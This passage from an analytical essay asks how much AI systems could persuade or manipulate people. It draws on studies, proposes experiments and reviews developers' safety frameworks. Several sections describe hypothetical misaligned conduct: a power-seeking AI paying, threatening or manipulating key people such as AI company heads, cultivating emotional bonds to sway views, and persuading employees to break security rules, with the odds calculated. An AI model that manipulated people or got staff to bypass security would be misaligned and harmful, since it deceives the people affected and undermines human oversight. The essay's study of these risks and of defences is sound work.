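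Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argue that a superintelligence could also pay people to help it. One of their examples is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an account on X. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin in 2024. They also expect a superintelligence to surprise people most in the areas they understand least, such as how their own minds work.

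### Five arguments for a very high ceiling

**Combined talents.** Some preachers, salespeople and politicians win over people whom others can't reach. A system that had learned from all of them could use whichever approach suited the listener. Suppose each of 20 gifted persuaders could win over 10% of the public. If a person's susceptibility to each persuader were independent of their susceptibility to the others, a system with all 20 persuaders' skills could win over 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, of the public. If the same tenth fell for all 20, it would still win over only 10%. Nobody has measured how much the groups overlap. The system would also have to know which approach to use on each person, since someone who had heard 19 failed pitches would be wary of the next.

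**Personal knowledge.** An AI could read a woman's messages, searches and purchases, and so know things about her that her friends don't. A reader commenting on the essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests simulating the target, trying many arguments on the simulation and using whichever works best. How much this helps depends on the quality of the simulation:

expected gain = r × 3.24 × (standard deviation of the arguments' effects on her)

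Here r is the correlation between the simulated and real effects, and 3.24 is the number of standard deviations by which the best of 1,000 arguments typically exceeds the average, if scores follow a bell curve. If the real effects have a standard deviation of two points, choosing the argument that scores best in the simulation gains 1.3 points when r is 0.2 and 5.2 points when r is 0.8. The digital twins that answered new questions had a correlation of about 0.2, though it was measured across people rather than arguments.

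**Time.** According to the 2021 essay *Risks from AI persuasion*, friends and partners probably influence people's views far more than strangers do. It describes two ways an AI might gain such influence. A companion could form an emotional bond with someone over months and then sway their opinions as a charismatic spouse would. An assistant could be right so often about things its user can check that they trust it about things they can't, and let it choose their news. Neither would have to change a person's mind permanently if the person came back before the effect wore off. People do become attached to chatbots. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users protested, including some who regarded it as a companion, and the company restored it for paying customers within days.

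**Means other than persuasion.** A system could pay people, threaten them or control what they see. Some disagreements about "superpersuasion" are about whether it includes these methods. Threats and payments can certainly change behaviour, but they depend on secrets and money, so a system that had neither would first have to get them. A rival with more money could also outbid it.

A system seeking power may need to persuade only a few key people, not the public. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests it could back several ambitious people and help those who make progress, or win over the head of an AI company, whose models write code that runs almost everywhere.

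Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of persuading any one employee to break a security rule. If it could approach 50 employees without consequences, it would have a 92% chance of persuading at least one. But if each employee also has a 10% chance of reporting the attempt, and a report ends the campaign, its chance of success is at most 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10), or one in three, however many people it approaches. If two employees had to break the rule together, the chance would be at most one in nine. Ordinary security rules can therefore greatly reduce the AI's chance of success even if nobody becomes harder to persuade.

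### Would a slight advantage be enough?

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that it doesn't matter whether an AI could manipulate people without limit, because human dictators have taken over countries with human abilities. The essay responds to a friend of the author who thought that power works like an efficient market, in which people notice and resist anyone gaining an advantage. It replies that revolutions are common, that Lenin and Hitler wrote down their plans years before carrying them out, and that an AI could wait for a crisis as Lenin did.

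Hitler's speeches seem to have won few votes, as Selb and Munzert found, and he became chancellor in January 1933 because a handful of politicians persuaded President Hindenburg to appoint him. That fits the argument about key people better than the idea that he won over the nation with his oratory. But those politicians thought they could control him, and they had their own reasons for the deal. The essay also draws its cases from successful dictators. Many people with similar ambitions failed, so these cases can't show how often a talented plotter succeeds.

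### The sceptical case

The most general argument for a low ceiling comes from evolution. *Risks from AI persuasion* accepts a version of it, although the essay takes the danger seriously:

1. Our ancestors gained by influencing others and lost when others manipulated them.
2. Natural selection therefore improved both persuasion and resistance, each in response to the other.
3. Easy tricks that work on most people should be rare by now, and the best human persuaders may be close to the limit.

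Evolution put no comparable pressure on chess or higher mathematics, so it is less surprising that machines overtook humans there.

The expert-comparison experiments partly fit this argument. AI lost its lead when it had to write at human speed and length, so its arguments may not have been better word for word. But its lead without those restrictions shows that the human experts were not close to the limit of persuasion in a typed conversation.

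Evolution also adapts animals only to conditions their species has met. The biologist Niko Tinbergen showed that an oystercatcher, a shorebird, will try to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of its own. Oystercatchers had never faced such eggs, so natural selection had not removed the mistake. Humans learned to judge speakers who tire, have reputations and want things that other humans want. When a person writes a 600-word reply, the effort suggests that they care, but a chatbot can write one with almost no effort. The evolutionary argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that ordinary talk offers many easy, undiscovered ways to manipulate people, but a weaker reason to doubt that new media do.

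Evidence and interests also limit what people will believe. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They argued that such tasks have a high irreducible error and that human performance is already close to the limit. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes computational limits on human ability, as in chess, from intrinsic limits, as in writing, and limits on knowledge, as in medical research. He argues that most tasks are not like chess.

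*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, objects that humans can't judge from their own position how random the world is. Predictions of protein structure had stalled at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. The objection is a fair warning against assuming that nothing can improve on the point where humans stall. But people, unlike proteins, react to being predicted. A reader of AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, applied this point to persuasion, arguing that people who find something in the way of their goals work out what it is and adapt, so a persuader has to keep adjusting to them.

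The prediction about self-interest remains largely untested. The charity experiment doesn't settle it, because the sums were tiny and many donors are glad to have given. Human fraudsters regularly get people to act against their interests, so the open question is whether AI would do it much better.

Persuaders also compete for scarce attention, as the eight-week trial showed when hidden arguments barely changed anyone's views. Advertisers, campaigners and governments have long refined their techniques, and *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) raises the possibility that language models will add almost nothing to them. It also considers the opposite possibility, that people who treat chatbots as colleagues or partners will come to defer to them.

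Finally, a system improves fastest when it can quickly see whether it succeeded. A chess program can play millions of games against itself, while a system learning to persuade needs real people to practice on. *Risks from AI persuasion* calculates that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour. That is plenty for learning to shift what people say immediately afterwards, since Hackenburg and colleagues made a small model more persuasive with far fewer. But it takes a year to find out whether a year-long friendship changed how somebody lives. A company could run millions of such friendships at once, but ten successive rounds of them would still take at least ten years.

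### Do averages or the most susceptible people matter?

Sceptics rely mostly on averages, such as the tiny average effect of campaign contact. Those who fear manipulation reply that an average near zero is compatible with complete control over a few people. Cults, frauds and the delusions of some chatbot users show that extreme cases exist, but not that a persuader can choose the victim or the belief.

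People in key positions may be easier or harder to sway than average. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that the heads of AI companies are unusually susceptible, because they expect AI to turn out well and are biased towards what they have made. But they also have colleagues, lawyers and boards, and people try to influence them every day. The essay contains no measurements of either effect.

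Companies already send their staff simulated phishing emails to see who clicks, and a similar experiment could test the claim. Bank or laboratory employees who can approve something important would agree, months ahead, to unannounced attempts to get them to break a rule they know. Researchers would randomly assign each employee to an AI, an expert human tester or no attempt, and record who broke the rule and who reported an attempt. They would then repeat the experiment with new pretexts. If the same few employees gave in each time, an attacker could identify them, but their employer could also identify them and screen them out. Screening would not work if different people gave in each time.

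Repeating the test with each new generation of models would give the most direct evidence on this dispute. If manipulation has almost no limit, the share of people who give in should keep rising until nearly everybody does, but if the limit is low, the share should level off not far above the rate for the best human testers.

### Do time and personal knowledge raise the ceiling?

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, giving a chatbot personal information about people added very little to its effect on them, which supports the sceptics so far. But the models had only a few facts about each person and used them in one short conversation, so the experiments are a poor test of what an assistant could do after reading ten years of somebody's messages.

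The evidence on how influence changes over time is mixed. The effect of an AI conversation falls by more than half within a month, and cults lose most of their recruits despite having far more control over people than an AI conversation gives. But nobody has measured what repeated open conversations do. Suppose each one adds 10 points and 40% of any effect remains after a month. One conversation a month would eventually keep a person between 7 and 17 points from where they started, and one a week would push them up to 52 points away. Daily conversations would push them more than 300 points along a 100-point scale, which is impossible. Later conversations must therefore add less than the first at some point, and the two sides disagree about where that point is.

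A year-long trial could test this. Researchers would randomly assign volunteers to have either one persuasive conversation or one every week. Half of each group would talk to an assistant that remembers everything they have told it, and the other half to one that forgets. To avoid harm, the conversations could be about something minor, such as whether a town should replace its street lamps. The outcome could be a real choice, such as how volunteers split a small sum between campaigns for and against. Researchers would measure this choice again in every group a year after the conversations stopped.

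If weekly conversations persuaded people little more than a single one, and memory made no difference, the limit on persuasion would seem to come from the listener. The most worrying result would be a large gain from memory that grew month by month, because ordinary assistants already have long conversations with users and increasingly remember what was said.

### Does defence keep up with attack?

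A more capable AI could also advise the targets of persuasion. Forethought, a research group, describes a hopeful future in which AI makes it easier to find out what is true than to lie. *Risks from AI persuasion* proposes systems that distinguish manipulative from informative content, so that people can filter what they read. But it warns that people who fear manipulation may let themselves and their children see only what agrees with their ideology. Society could then split into isolated groups that resist both persuasion by other groups and correction of their own errors.

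Existing studies of defences have tested measures weaker than an adviser, such as labels and warnings, which helped little or inconsistently. Rival chatbots might cancel out much of each other's effect, but only if both sides have similar systems. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 462*, points out that leaving persuasive abilities to the market would make advertising far more effective, while reserving them for governments could help authoritarian regimes stay in power.

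Researchers could test whether defences against AI persuasion improve as fast as the persuasion itself. Participants would talk with an AI persuader, and some would also have an AI adviser that reads the conversation and comments on it. The experiment would use an older and a newer model in each role. If upgrading both left the persuader's effect about the same, defence would be keeping up. If the effect grew, persuasion would be improving faster, and the adviser would at best delay the problem. Some participants should also have to open the adviser themselves, because a defence that people forget to use does little good. Even if the adviser worked well in the experiment, the company that supplies it could slant its advice, and many people may use one assistant for both roles.

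### How AI developers' safety frameworks treat persuasion

The main AI companies publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and how they will respond if a model has them, but their treatment of persuasion has diverged. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy. Its most serious risk level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, which is close to the claim of near-unlimited manipulation. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium risk for persuasion.

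In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories and said it would deal with the risk through its rules on how models behave and how customers use them, such as a ban on using its products for political campaigning. Google DeepMind instead added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, which covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic recognised the risk but said that nobody yet understood persuasion well enough for the company to make commitments about it.

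The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which all three companies signed in 2025, reduces these differences. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess harmful manipulation, including attempts to influence whole populations or important decision-makers.

A threshold for persuasiveness is hard to set because persuasion can also help people. According to the University of Birmingham, Dawn Bloxwich, a director at Google DeepMind, gave the example of persuading someone to eat better and said her teams were always working on more robust tests of persuasiveness.

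These thresholds mostly concern deliberate manipulation. Altman has said that he worries more about manipulation that nobody intends. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, recorded in October 2025, he imagined the whole world talking to one model that learns from its users and "just subtly convinces you of something". His interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he found people hard to persuade. Tests of a model's ability to manipulate on request would miss this unintended influence, but a company could look for it by randomly giving users different versions of its model and comparing their opinions months later.
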